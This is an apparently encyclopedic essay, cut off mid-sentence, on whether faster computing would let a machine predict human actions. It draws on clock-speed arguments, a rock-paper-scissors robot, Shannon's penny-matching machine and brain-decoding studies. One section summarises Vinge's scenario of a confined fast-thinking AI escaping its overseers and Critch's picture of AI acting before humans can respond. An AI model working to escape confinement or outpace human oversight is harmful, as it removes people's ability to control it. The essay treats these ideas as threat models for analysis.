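# Would a faster machine out-predict humans? Computing speed, prediction and intelligence

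## The claim that a faster machine would foresee what people do

Computers carry out elementary operations far faster than the human brain. A processor completes a few billion steps a second, while a nerve cell fires at most a few hundred times a second. Since at least the early 1990s, writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn conclusions from this gap about what a machine with a humanlike mind could do, and some arguments about the dangers of AI start from it. One tempting conclusion is that such a machine would always know what a human opponent was going to do before he did it.

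That conclusion combines a claim about hardware with a claim about prediction, where a prediction is a statement about an action made before the action has begun. Calculating speed and the ability to predict actions don't always go together. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any person but can't predict what anyone will do. An old friend can often tell what someone will order for dinner, even if that friend is very bad at mental arithmetic.

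### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four steps.

1. Electronic components switch far faster than neurons.
2. A mind running on such components would therefore think faster than a person.
3. A mind that does more thinking in each second anticipates events better.
4. So it would know people's actions before they take them.

This argument is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed below lays out all of its steps. Most argue that a fast mind could outwork or outmanoeuvre people, and they concentrate on steps 1 and 2. The closest thing to a defence of step 3 comes from the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) writes that natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what-if's" in their heads, and machines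 would run those simulations much faster still. A what-if is a small prediction, so the passage connects speed with foresight. But Vinge is discussing problem-solving and invention, and he does not mention foreseeing what particular people will do.

The later sections take up cases that bear on different steps.

| Case | Step under test | What the case separates |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 4 | Seeing a move early from guessing it beforehand |
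| Brain recordings | 4 | Speed from access to better information |
| Weather forecasting | 3 | More computation from better measurements |
| Chess and Diplomacy | 3 | Playing well from predicting the other player |
| StarCraft and stock trading | 2 and 4 | Acting first from knowing first |
| Forecasts of choices, lives and world events | 3 and 4 | More data and computing from the unpredictability of people |
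| Tests of human and machine intelligence | 2 and 3 | Quick answers from good ones |
| Language models | 1, 2 and 3 | Faster chips from longer reasoning and better models |

### From component speed to speed of thought

The figures that most often support step 1 come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom writes that neurons peak at about 200 Hz (200 firings a second), while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz (two billion ticks a second), a ratio of ten million.

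For each second of ordinary time, a mind running a million times faster than a human one has a million seconds of subjective time, or about 11.6 days. A speed-up of 10,000 gives it a little under three hours, and the full ten million gives it almost four months. Even a hundred-fold speed-up, which is modest by the standards of this literature, gives it a minute and forty seconds.

The factor of ten million, though, compares single components. Bostrom himself notes that because neurons are slow, the brain relies on doing many operations at once. Anything it does in under a second can involve not much more than a hundred operations in sequence, spread over somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons. Counting all the operations, rather than the speed of one component, nearly closes the gap. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell takes about 10<sup>15</sup> synapses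 (the connections between neurons), each with a cycle of a hundredth of a second, and calculates a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Summit, the fastest computer of early 2019, managed about 10<sup>18</sup>, ten times as many, but used about a million times more power. Russell warns that such comparisons are not especially meaningful, and supercomputers have grown since. Still, a factor that can be ten or ten million depending on what one counts is weak support for a claim about the speed of thought.

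A more careful version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire a hundred times a second. It assumes that the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in strict sequence. At a billion operations a second, a machine could then do the work of a million spikes each second. That is 10,000 times a neuron's rate, so the machine's mind would run 10,000 times faster than a human one.

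Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, objects to this kind of calculation in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). The clock in a graphics processor of the kind that runs AI models ticks about once a nanosecond, but nothing useful happens in that time. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading from or writing to even the nearest small store of memory takes about 30 ticks. The objection is sound, but it weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument less than it weakens a bare ratio of ten million. Their thousand sequential operations allow for a 30-tick delay. A single firing of a neuron is not a thought either, so the biological figure overstates the brain's speed in the same way.

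They acknowledge the larger gap in their estimate, which is that it covers only the steps needed to pass on the information in a spike. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on that computation, though they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand steps in series. They present the 10,000 as a statement about what physics allows, and say computers will be faster than people once somebody has worked out how to make them do the right sort of computation. On those terms step 2 is plausible, but it is a claim about a possible machine. It doesn't measure how fast existing language models reason, which depends on much besides clock speed.

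Recent growth in computing performance has come mainly from design changes other than higher clock rates. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* lists 5.5 GHz as the highest standard clock rate for a production processor, reached by an IBM chip in August 2012, and an overclocking record of about 8.8 GHz, set that November in a bath of liquid nitrogen. Both are within a factor of five of Bostrom's 2 GHz.

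Clock speed, thinking speed and reaction time are different quantities. Clock speed is how many elementary steps a processor performs per second. Thinking speed is how long a system takes over a given piece of reasoning, compared with a person. It depends on the task, so a calculator that does long division faster than any person doesn't necessarily think faster in general. Reaction time is the delay between an event and the response to it. It includes the time taken by sensors, cables and motors as well as by thought, so a machine that thinks quickly can still react slowly if its arm is slow.

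The last quantity is the number of copies. A thousand copies of a mind, all running at human pace, do a thousand days' work in a day, but a problem that takes one of them an hour of consecutive reasoning still takes an hour. Copies can, however, learn more. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that thousands of identical digital agents can each study different data and then pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, the numbers that store a neural network's knowledge. He gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Bostrom also lists copying and memory sharing as advantages separate from speed. If a machine some day predicts people well because its copies have studied millions of them, a slower machine with the same training would make the same predictions a little later.

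### The case for speed

Vinge's version is a thought experiment about confinement. Some of his contemporaries hoped that people could lock up a superhuman machine and use its results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over a period of years the prisoner would surely find a way to escape. Each of those years would last about 32 seconds for the masters. He calls such a fast-thinking mind "weak superhumanity" and reckons that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would be more than 57,000 years to the mind itself.

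Bostrom uses the term speed superintelligence, which Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* defines as a system that has the abilities of an ordinary human mind but is much faster. Bostrom contrasts it with quality superintelligence, a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better. His simplest example of speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. In a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That last figure is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over 900 years.

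Then comes the scene that people remember. A friend drops a teacup. To the 10,000-fold mind the cup sinks towards the carpet for hours, while the expectation of the crash spreads through the friend's brain and out along his nerves, until his body slowly takes on the posture of dismay. The fast mind has time to order a new cup, read a couple of papers and take a nap. (Bostrom is a little generous. A fall of one metre lasts about 0.45 seconds, which makes an hour and a quarter.)

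Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, uses a film for the same purpose. Over about twelve years, he had found that people ask for a single story of how AI goes wrong, think of a way to prevent that particular story, and go back to feeling safe. He began instead to show them slow-motion footage of people on a station platform, most of whom appear motionless. He then asks them to picture a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act ten million times faster than humans, who stand about like plants or rocks. He has tried the comparison on about thirty people, half of them with the film. He reports that all of them seemed more thoughtful afterwards, and that those who had watched the film spent longer coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. These informal results concern how the comparison affects people and are not evidence of what machines could do.

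The film also slows people down far less than the ten-million-fold in the claim. Viewers who tried to work out its slow-down arrived at figures between 26-fold and 100-fold. At ten-million-fold, half a minute of footage would cover three microseconds on the platform. This gap helps Critch as much as it hurts him. It can be read as a sign that he exaggerated, but people already look frozen at a hundred-fold, and his argument would work with a much smaller factor than ten million.

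Yudkowsky and Soares treat speed as one advantage among several. They describe geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences, and they count any improvement in the quality of thinking as a further advantage. They think a strong lead on one or two dimensions may be enough, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. In *LLMs can be faster*, the essayist Gwern argues more cautiously that even AIs that never become much more intelligent than people could become much faster, because no law of nature limits thought to human speed.

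Together, these arguments make a good case for their intended conclusion. A mind of human quality with days to think for every second of ordinary time would be a formidable opponent, and the objections to clock-speed arithmetic don't rule out such a mind.

### Reacting, planning and predicting

These examples involve strikingly little prediction. In the teacup scene, the cup has already left the friend's hand, and the fast mind is reacting to an event under way, with a great deal of time to choose its response. It can work out that the cup will hit the carpet, as the friend can, and it can watch his alarm spread because the alarm has begun. Bostrom does not suggest that it knew a minute earlier that he would drop the cup.

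Vinge's prisoner is planning how to achieve his own ends. His plan rests on some expectations about other people, and if he badly misjudged his guards he would stay in the house. But given time, he can prepare for several things the guards might do, and so escape without predicting which one they will choose. Critch's machines build and act so fast that people seem to stand still. They have little need to foresee what people will do, because the matter is settled before people act.

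Even one person makes decisions on very different timescales. Eric Jang's *Ultra Instinct* (2025) compares decisions to a spectrum of frequencies. People choose projects at work slowly, choose lunch more quickly, and swerve to avoid a crash very quickly. Jang puts balsa and cecropia trees at the slow end. They grow hollow trunks and shallow roots so that they can quickly outgrow their neighbours, a strategy that unfolds so slowly that people hardly recognise it as intelligent behaviour. A faster machine has its clearest advantage in predicting the quick decisions. For a slow one, such as which job a person will take next year, a human forecaster also has months to think.

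A fast enough reaction can look like foresight. Suppose a gesture takes three-tenths of a second from the first muscle twitch to the end. At a million-fold speed-up, that is equivalent to about three and a half days. A machine that detected the twitch could analyze it and have a response ready before the hand stopped moving, and the person would feel that it had read his mind. By the definition used here, this would not be prediction, because the movement had already begun. Someone who waits before moving, or who hides the twitch, defeats a machine that reacts but not one that predicts.

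A very fast mind would also spend most of its time waiting for new information. Russell describes a self-driving taxi with cameras that take thirty pictures a second. At a million-fold speed-up, the mind would have more than nine hours of thinking time between pictures. It could study the last picture as often as it liked, but it would get no new information about the world until the next one arrived. Sensors with more frames per second would help up to a point, after which the limit would be how quickly a person's behavior reveals anything new.

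### The fast dog and the wrong answer

Critch says that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient, but is a big deal in a lot of scenarios. Vinge gave the best-known illustration of why it is not sufficient, in the same essay as the prisoner example. He writes that "strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. He imagines a dog whose mind has been sped up enormously: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in less than nine hours, and would gain experience but not human insight. Vinge thought that much speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model, in which minds are only faster, and that the strong model was a better guide to the future.

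The dog example appeals to intuition and proves nothing by itself. A defender of speed can fairly reply that it doesn't apply, since a speed superintelligence is by definition as capable as a human mind, and humans given a thousand years do arrive at new insights. The example still illustrates that speed multiplies whatever ability a mind already has. A mind that understands people poorly would do more poor thinking in the same time, so step 3 cannot rest on speed alone.

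Russell makes this point more bluntly, against the old idea of computers as "super-brains" that are "faster than Einstein". If you run a poorly designed algorithm on a faster computer, he writes, "it just means you get the wrong answer more quickly". He repeated the point to the interviewer Kurt Andersen in Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*. But when asked whether hardware or ideas had produced the recent advances in AI, he said it was a bit of both, because researchers find an algorithm that would be valuable if it ran fast enough, and then somebody pays for the hardware. His broader claim in the book, that software and not hardware was holding AI back, dates from 2019, and language models have since seriously challenged it. His narrower point still holds, because running a method faster does not correct what it gets wrong about people.

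Russell and *If Anyone Builds It* disagree about how much power a single advantage gives. Russell grants machines enormous advantages in data, bandwidth and raw speed. But he points to chimpanzees, which he says have much better short-term memories than humans, even for strings of digits, and have gained no power over humans from it. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the conquistadors as an example of a single advantage that did bring power. Neither example is about speed of thought, so neither shows which kind of advantage speed is. The answer probably varies with the task.

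There is a mathematical reason why speed helps little with some tasks. Russell's example is deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. With a million regions, some maps may require something like 2<sup>1000</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>275</sup> years on Summit. A laptop at the physical limits of computation, which would be some 10<sup>33</sup> times faster than Summit, would still need 10<sup>242</sup> years. The number of things people might do can grow in the same way as a forecaster looks further ahead. If each remark in a conversation has ten plausible replies, every further turn multiplies the possibilities by ten, and a machine that checks them all can look exactly six turns further ahead when it becomes a million times faster. A good forecaster would use a better model of the speaker to identify the likely replies instead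 of checking them all.

Bostrom has an answer to much of this. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, distinguishes what each form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can eventually bring about. The forms are equal in the second respect, because each could create the others. A fast mind that predicts people badly could use its extra thinking time to design a mind that predicts them well. Russell's account gives this some support, since he thinks the main effect of faster machines has been to speed up research by shortening experiments. But this applies only to experiments that run inside a computer, and an experiment that depends on a person's decision still takes as long as the person takes to decide.

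Whether step 3 holds in a given case therefore depends on why the forecasts go wrong. Suppose a man orders coffee on seven mornings out of ten and tea on the rest. A forecaster who knows only this should predict coffee every day and will be right seven times in ten. Having 11.6 days to think before each order won't improve that, because the forecaster has nothing else to analyze. If the forecaster also has five years of records covering the man's orders, bedtimes and diary, along with the weather, the extra time may reveal that he orders tea whenever he has slept badly. Thinking then improves the forecast until there are no more patterns left to find in the records. A human analyst could find the same patterns after a month with a spreadsheet, but that would be too late to predict this morning's order.

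## Rock-paper-scissors: reacting faster and predicting better

Both players in rock-paper-scissors are supposed to show their hands at the same moment, so a machine that wins far more than its share must either see the other hand early or guess the move beforehand. Engineers have built both kinds of machine. Seeing the hand early takes very fast hardware, but guessing already worked in the 1950s with parts about as slow as a nerve cell.

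### A robot that never loses

In 2012 the Ishikawa Oku Laboratory at the University of Tokyo presented a robot hand that beats people at *janken*, the Japanese version of the game, every time. In the laboratory's description, which Geeks are Sexy's *That’s not Fair* (2012) reproduced, the person plays on the count of three and the robot makes the winning shape on the same count. Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa (2015), in *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System*, timed the exchange with a camera that took 3,000 pictures a second. It goes like this, in thousandths of a second (ms):

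1. At 0 ms the person's hand starts to change shape.
2. Every 2 ms, software examines the hand through a separate high-speed camera. It reduces the picture to black and white, finds a fingertip, and scans along a line just behind that tip. The number of changes between black and white along the line indicates how many fingers are out, and so which of the three shapes the hand is taking.
3. At about 30 ms the robot's fingers start to move towards the shape that wins.
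4. At about 60 ms both hands have finished. The person takes about 60 ms over the whole movement, and the robot takes no more than 30.

The person sees the two hands move at the same time. Katsuki and colleagues estimate that people can recognize about 30 images a second, or one every 33 ms, so a delay of 30 ms is too short to notice.

The robot picks its move when the person is about halfway through making his, so it is reacting rather than predicting. Until the person's fingers move, the system has no basis for choosing one shape over another. To know the move earlier, the robot would need other evidence, such as the brain signals that precede a movement.

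McLeod (2013), in *Japanese robot wins Rock, Paper, Scissors every time*, writes that the robot "has to cheat". The Robot Report's *This rock paper scissors robot has never lost to a human* says it uses high-speed vision to "anticipate" its opponent and has won before the person has thrown. McLeod is closer to the truth. The robot does work out the finished shape from a half-formed one, which is anticipation of a sort, but it looks only about 30 ms ahead and does so by watching the move itself.

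A simple change to the game would show the difference between reacting faster and predicting better. If both players wrote their choices on cards and turned them over together, the robot's camera would have no hand movement to film. A robot that then chose at random would, on average, win a third of the rounds, draw a third and lose a third.

The speed of the robot's processor also contributes little to its success. The control computer was an ordinary desktop PC with a 3.16 GHz chip, running Windows XP. A chip a million times faster could cut a millisecond or two from the recognition step, but the robot would still have to wait for the person's fingers to move far enough to reveal the shape, and then for its own fingers to move. A fast camera and a hand whose joints can turn 180 degrees in a tenth of a second make the robot unbeatable. According to Tech Briefs' *Rock-Paper-Scissors Robot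 Has 100% Winning Rate*, the laboratory's third version added a tracking system that follows the person's hand, which again improved the robot's vision. Reacting first can be very valuable in other settings, such as stock trading.

### Guessing machines made of relays

Matching pennies is a simpler game than rock-paper-scissors. Each player secretly picks heads or tails, and both reveal their picks together. One player wins a penny if the picks match, and the other wins it if they differ. The player who wants a match wins a round exactly when he correctly guesses his opponent's choice, so his score measures how well he predicts.

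In the 1950s two researchers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, built machines to play it against their colleagues. David Hagelbarger described his in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956). He thought a computer that could adjust to changing conditions might be useful to a telephone company, because its many customers have changing needs. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a smaller machine on the same principle and described it in a 1953 memo, "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine".

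Both machines used relays, which are switches opened and closed by an electromagnet. A relay typically takes several milliseconds to switch, so it is no faster than a neuron firing 200 times a second. Neither machine therefore had the supposed hardware speed advantage over the brain.

*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how both machines worked. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated its choice or switched, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation, it kept a counter between −3 and +3 that recorded whether repeating or switching would have won in the past. It also stored the results of its last two plays in that situation. If it had won both, it followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the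 counter with odds of three to one. If it had lost both, it chose at random.

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3 per cent, according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). A machine that chose by tossing coins would win about 4,898 on average, and luck would rarely move that total by more than 100 either way. Hagelbarger's machine won 320 more than that average. Its win rate also understates how predictable the players were, because it chose at random in some of those rounds.

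Shannon's version recorded what the human did instead of what the machine should have done. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reprints the core of the memo. There are again eight situations, now defined by whether the player won or lost, whether he then repeated his choice or switched, and whether he won or lost after that. In each situation, he can next repeat or switch. If he did the same thing the last two times that situation arose, the machine predicts that he will do it again. Otherwise it chooses at random.

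Suppose a player picks heads and loses, switches to tails, and loses again. The machine looks up "lost, switched, lost". If he switched both of the last two times he was in that position, the machine predicts another switch and plays heads. If he switched once and stayed once, it picks at random. After the round, it stores what he did and drops the older of the two entries for that situation. Two entries for each of eight situations make 16 bits of memory, the figure given in a South China Morning Post book review.

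In the memo's opening, quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had analyzed this game mathematically, and that Edgar Allan Poe had treated its psychology in "The Purloined Letter", where a character wins by reading his opponents. He writes that the machine is closer to Poe's method than to von Neumann's. It uses no theory of ideal play and only searches for its opponent's habits.

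The evidence on how Shannon's machine did against people is anecdotal. According to the same review, it beat everyone who played it. The writer William Poundstone told Mother Jones (*How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers*, 2014) that, of everyone who tried, only Shannon could beat it.

Hagelbarger reported that when the two machines played each other over several thousand games, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45 with only about half as many relays. He attributed this to its agility. A counter in Hagelbarger's machine that has reached +3 needs four contrary results to reverse, whereas Shannon's memory can reverse after two. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both machines in software and ran ten matches of 200 plays. Shannon's design won all ten, by 112.8 to 87.2 on average, but Hagelbarger's was ahead in three of them after 50 plays. Breazu and colleagues attribute those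 early leads to the lack of data in both memories at the start.

That lack of data would have limited any hardware, because each round adds only one observation of the opponent, and those observations are split among eight situations.

### What later programs added

Later programs scored better by using more of the information in the same record of plays. Breazu and colleagues wrote a predictor that finds the longest earlier stretch matching the most recent plays and predicts that the opponent will do what he did after that stretch. It found matches up to five plays long, while Shannon's situations cover only two plays. Over 200 plays, it beat their copy of Shannon's machine by an average of 113.7 to 86.3. It usually beat people too, but Breazu and colleagues published no scores for those games because the results varied a lot from person to person and the sample was too small.

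The best-known modern example is the "Aaronson oracle", named after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The player presses the left and right arrow keys as randomly as possible while the program tries to guess each press. *This Programme Can Read Your Mind*, a blog post by someone who built a version, explains that the program searches the player's past moves for "5-grams", or runs of five presses. Two keys allow only 32 such runs, so after a few hundred presses most players have repeated each one several times and patterns in what they press next have begun to appear. The Magnet's *Take this online test* says that the program is often right about 70 per cent of the time, but this figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a newsletter, not an experiment.

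Tian and colleagues ran a proper comparison. In their game, the program hides a treasure on the left or the right and the player chooses where to dig. The program models the player as reasoning to some depth about her opponent. At level 0, she expects the treasure to be where it was last time and digs there. At level 1, she expects the program to predict that she will dig in the same place again and hide the treasure on the other side, so she switches. Higher levels are possible, but with only two sides to choose from, the fifth level gives the same choice as the first, which leaves four patterns. The program estimates which pattern the player is following and how likely she is to change it after a win or a loss.

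Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose at random, in random order and without knowing that the programs differed. The random program's average score ended close to zero. The predicting program kept gaining over the rounds and beat 27 of the 30 volunteers. Without a real edge, its chance of beating that many would have been less than one in 200,000. The people and the game were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the program's model of its opponent.

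Whether people really reason in levels is less clear. Tian and colleagues also ran their program against simulated players who followed the theory exactly, and it gained only slightly faster than it had against humans. They take this as indirect evidence for the theory. But a program that only counted players' habits, as Shannon's did, might have gained at a similar rate, and they did not test one on the same volunteers.

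### The limit that randomness sets

All of these programs depend on the opponent having habits. They gain nothing against a player who chooses evenly at random, and a line of algebra is enough to prove that no improvement in the machine can change this.

Let *p* be the chance that the player picks heads, given everything the machine knows before the round. Let *q* be the chance that the machine guesses heads. The machine is right if both are heads or both are tails, so its chance of being right is

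*a* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If the player is equally likely to pick either side, then *p* is ½ and the formula becomes ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*), which equals ½ whatever the machine's choice, *q*. The result is the same whether *q* came from a relay, a supercomputer or a century of subjective thought.

If the machine wins one unit when it is right and loses one when it is wrong, its average gain per round is *a* − (1 − *a*), or 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the fraction of rounds it predicts correctly. A predictor that is right 60 per cent of the time therefore gains an average of 0.2 units per round, or 30 units over a 150-round game.

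| Guesser and opponent | Share of rounds won | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Any machine against a fair coin it can't see | 50% | 0 |
| Hagelbarger's machine against people | 53.3% | 0.07 |
| Shannon's machine against Hagelbarger's | about 55% | 0.10 |
| A guesser that is right three times in five | 60% | 0.20 |
| The Aaronson oracle against people | often about 70% | 0.40 |

A player who favours one option also limits how accurately anyone can predict their choices. If someone picks heads 60 per cent of the time, with no other pattern, the best strategy is to guess heads every round and be right 60 per cent of the time. A less skilful guesser with the same information might copy the proportions and guess heads in only 60 per cent of rounds, which lowers their accuracy by eight percentage points, to 52 per cent.

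The phrase "given everything the machine knows" matters because a player who strictly alternates between heads and tails picks each half the time, yet anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict him perfectly. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, argue that randomising one's own moves is easy, but that recognising when an opponent's moves are not random "can be arbitrarily hard". They imagine a player, Bob, who produces 0101 and so on for 40 moves. A fair coin would give exactly that sequence with a probability of one in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about one in a trillion, but every other sequence of 40 is equally likely, however messy.

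Bob's opponent should still expect the pattern to continue. Suppose she initially thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that he would play 0101 throughout. The rule would always produce these 40 moves, while a coin would produce them about once in a trillion tries, so by the end the odds are about a million to one in favour of the rule. The messy sequence doesn't help her predict his next move unless she can think of a rule that would have produced it.

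Computing speed can help find the rule. Suppose Bob takes his moves from a computer program that turns a secret starting number, the seed, into a random-looking series. If the seed has 32 binary digits, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities. A fast machine that knew the program could try them all, and after about 40 observed moves usually only one would still fit. The machine could then predict all of Bob's later moves. But Bob can easily lengthen the seed. If the program has no hidden weakness, 20 more digits make the search about a million times longer, which cancels a million-fold advantage in speed.

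### How badly people randomise

The obvious objection is that people don't choose randomly, as a coin flip would. According to Duane Bailey, Shannon himself thought people were a poor source of random behavior. Bailey writes that players of his online version of the machine will find it quite difficult to keep its success rate below 50 per cent.

The scores above show that the objection is correct. People who were trying to be unpredictable lost to a machine with 16 bits of memory, but their play was far from fully predictable. A machine would achieve a 70 per cent success rate against someone who was completely predictable in 40 per cent of rounds and tossed a fair coin in the rest. Hagelbarger's 53 per cent leaves even more of the play unexplained. A better program would presumably find some of the remaining patterns, but we can't tell from these results how many there are.

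People can also exploit the machine, because its guesses follow a pattern too. Anyone who knows its rule and can keep track of the record can work out the next guess and do the opposite. *This Programme Can Read Your Mind* reports that its author wrote a program that can beat any 5-gram predictor. Shannon, the one person said to have beaten his machine, knew exactly how it worked. This is one reason to build some randomness into a predictor. Tian and colleagues' program departs from its best guess about one time in twenty, even when it has high confidence in its estimate of the player's level, which makes it harder to predict but reduces its winnings.

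A player who doubts he can choose randomly can toss a coin out of sight before each round and obey the result. Then *p* is ½ and the machine is back to 50 per cent. In rock-paper-scissors he can roll a die instead, with two faces for each shape. A biased coin also works if he tosses it twice each round. He plays heads if it lands heads then tails, plays tails if it lands tails then heads, and starts again if both tosses are the same. Those two orders are equally likely however biased the coin is.

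A player who obeys a coin also stops winning more often than he loses, because he can't exploit his opponent's mistakes. In most of life, people have reasons to prefer one action to another, and someone choosing lunch isn't trying to be unpredictable. The 50 per cent limit therefore protects people only when they want to hide their choice and don't mind which option they choose.

The protection also fails if the machine can see the coin or calculate how it will land. The coin's speed, spin and height as it leaves the thumb largely determine which side will be up when the player catches it. A camera like the Tokyo robot's would take about 250 pictures during a half-second toss. If those were sharp enough to measure the spin, a fast computer could calculate the result, and therefore the player's move, while the coin was still in the air and before the player knew it. That would be a real prediction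 of a human action, and it would depend on speed.

The machine's success would depend just as much on the camera. The player could toss the coin inside a closed box, or let it bounce on a hard floor, where small measurement errors grow with every bounce. He could also toss it 150 times the night before and bring a list of the results in his pocket. The machine would then have to see the list to predict his moves, and a faster processor wouldn't help it do that.

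## Predicting a decision from the brain that makes it

The Tokyo robot had no evidence of what the player would choose until the player's fingers moved. The player's brain becomes active earlier, so a machine that could read that activity would have some evidence while the hand was still at rest. Since the 1980s, neuroscientists have measured how early this evidence appears and how much it reveals about the decision. Their results also help in judging the bolder proposal of copying a person's whole brain into a computer and running the copy faster than the person.

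### Signals that come before a movement

The physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1983. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* describes how people watched a clock while electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity. They flexed a wrist whenever they decided to, and noted where the clock stood when they first felt the urge. They put the urge about 200 milliseconds (ms) before the movement. A slow shift in voltage called the readiness potential began about 550 ms before the movement, some 350 ms ahead of the reported urge.

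This signal is of limited use for forecasting. It is too faint to detect reliably before a single movement, so Libet averaged recordings of about forty movements, aligned at the moment each began. His participants also had only one movement to make, so the experiment couldn't show whether brain activity reveals which of two actions a person will choose.

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of nerve activity and took one picture every two seconds. A new letter appeared on a screen every half-second. Whenever they felt like it, participants pressed a button with either the left or the right index finger, then reported which letter had been showing when they made up their minds. They pressed,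 on average, 21.6 seconds into each trial, and in almost nine trials out of ten they placed the decision within the last second before the press. Soon and colleagues screened 36 volunteers for people who used both hands about equally often, and analyzed the scans of twelve.

They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell the scans that came before left presses from those that came before right presses. They trained it on nine of each person's ten scanning sessions and tested it on the tenth. Two regions gave advance information about the choice: the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and an area further back around the precuneus. The earliest information appeared seven seconds before the reported decision. Blood oxygen lags behind nerve activity by a few seconds, so they put the true lead at up to ten seconds. *Timing and awareness of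 movement decisions* gives the accuracy as 55 to 60 per cent, where tossing a coin would score 50.

Bode, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner aimed only at the frontopolar cortex (*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, 2011). With eleven people, their predictions were better than chance from about seven and a half seconds before the decision and reached 57 per cent accuracy just before it. The informative area was on the left side of the brain, whereas Soon and colleagues had found theirs on the right.

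These results are far from a live forecast. Bode and colleagues' classifier compared the average pattern before all the left presses in a five-minute session with the average before all the right ones. A session held about eleven presses, so each average combined five or six. A single press would presumably be harder to predict. The analysts also knew when each press had happened and counted back from it, whereas someone watching the scanner live would not know whether the next press was seven seconds away or twenty. *Predict or classify* (2016) calls this practice time-locking and describes its role in such work as deceptive. Soon and colleagues also tried to predict the timing, and could do so to some extent from about five seconds ahead, but mainly from different brain regions.

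The same accuracy may be possible without brain scans. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska, in *How predictable are "spontaneous decisions" and "hidden intentions"?* (2012), trained a classifier only on people's earlier button presses, much as Shannon's machine used earlier plays, and reached accuracies comparable to those from the scans. This raised the suspicion that the scans held traces of the last choice rather than the beginnings of the next. Allefeld and colleagues defended the original interpretation in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (2014). Bode and colleagues had found a non-random order of presses in only one session out of 110, though they admit that eleven presses are too few for that test to reveal much. The dispute matters to neuroscientists, but a forecaster would be right about 60 per cent of the time in either case.

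### Recordings from single neurons

Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, measured brain activity much closer to its source. Their twelve patients had severe epilepsy, and surgeons had placed electrodes inside their brains to find where the seizures started. The patients watched a clock hand that went round every 2.6 seconds, pressed a key whenever they felt the urge, and then reported where the hand had been when the urge came. The electrodes recorded 1,019 neurons across all the patients.

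Some neurons fired faster as the decision approached, and others fired more slowly. One fired about four times a second at rest and twelve at its peak, and began to speed up about 700 ms before the reported urge. A classifier using 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, a region that helps prepare movements, was right more than 80 per cent of the time 700 ms before the urge.

Fried's 80 per cent and Soon's 60 per cent measure different things. Fried and colleagues' classifier detected that a decision was coming by distinguishing activity shortly before it from activity a second or two earlier. The main experiment had only one key, so there was no choice of key to predict. In three further patients who could choose which hand to use, activity in 83 neurons predicted the hand well above chance, but that is a small sample. The 256 neurons came from different people, and the analysis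 treated them as if they belonged to one brain. In one session that recorded 37 neurons together in a single patient, accuracy was 73 per cent half a second before the urge.

### How much information 60 per cent gives

Information theory offers a way to compare these scores. One bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. If a forecaster is right a fraction *a* of the time, and errs equally often in both directions, each forecast supplies

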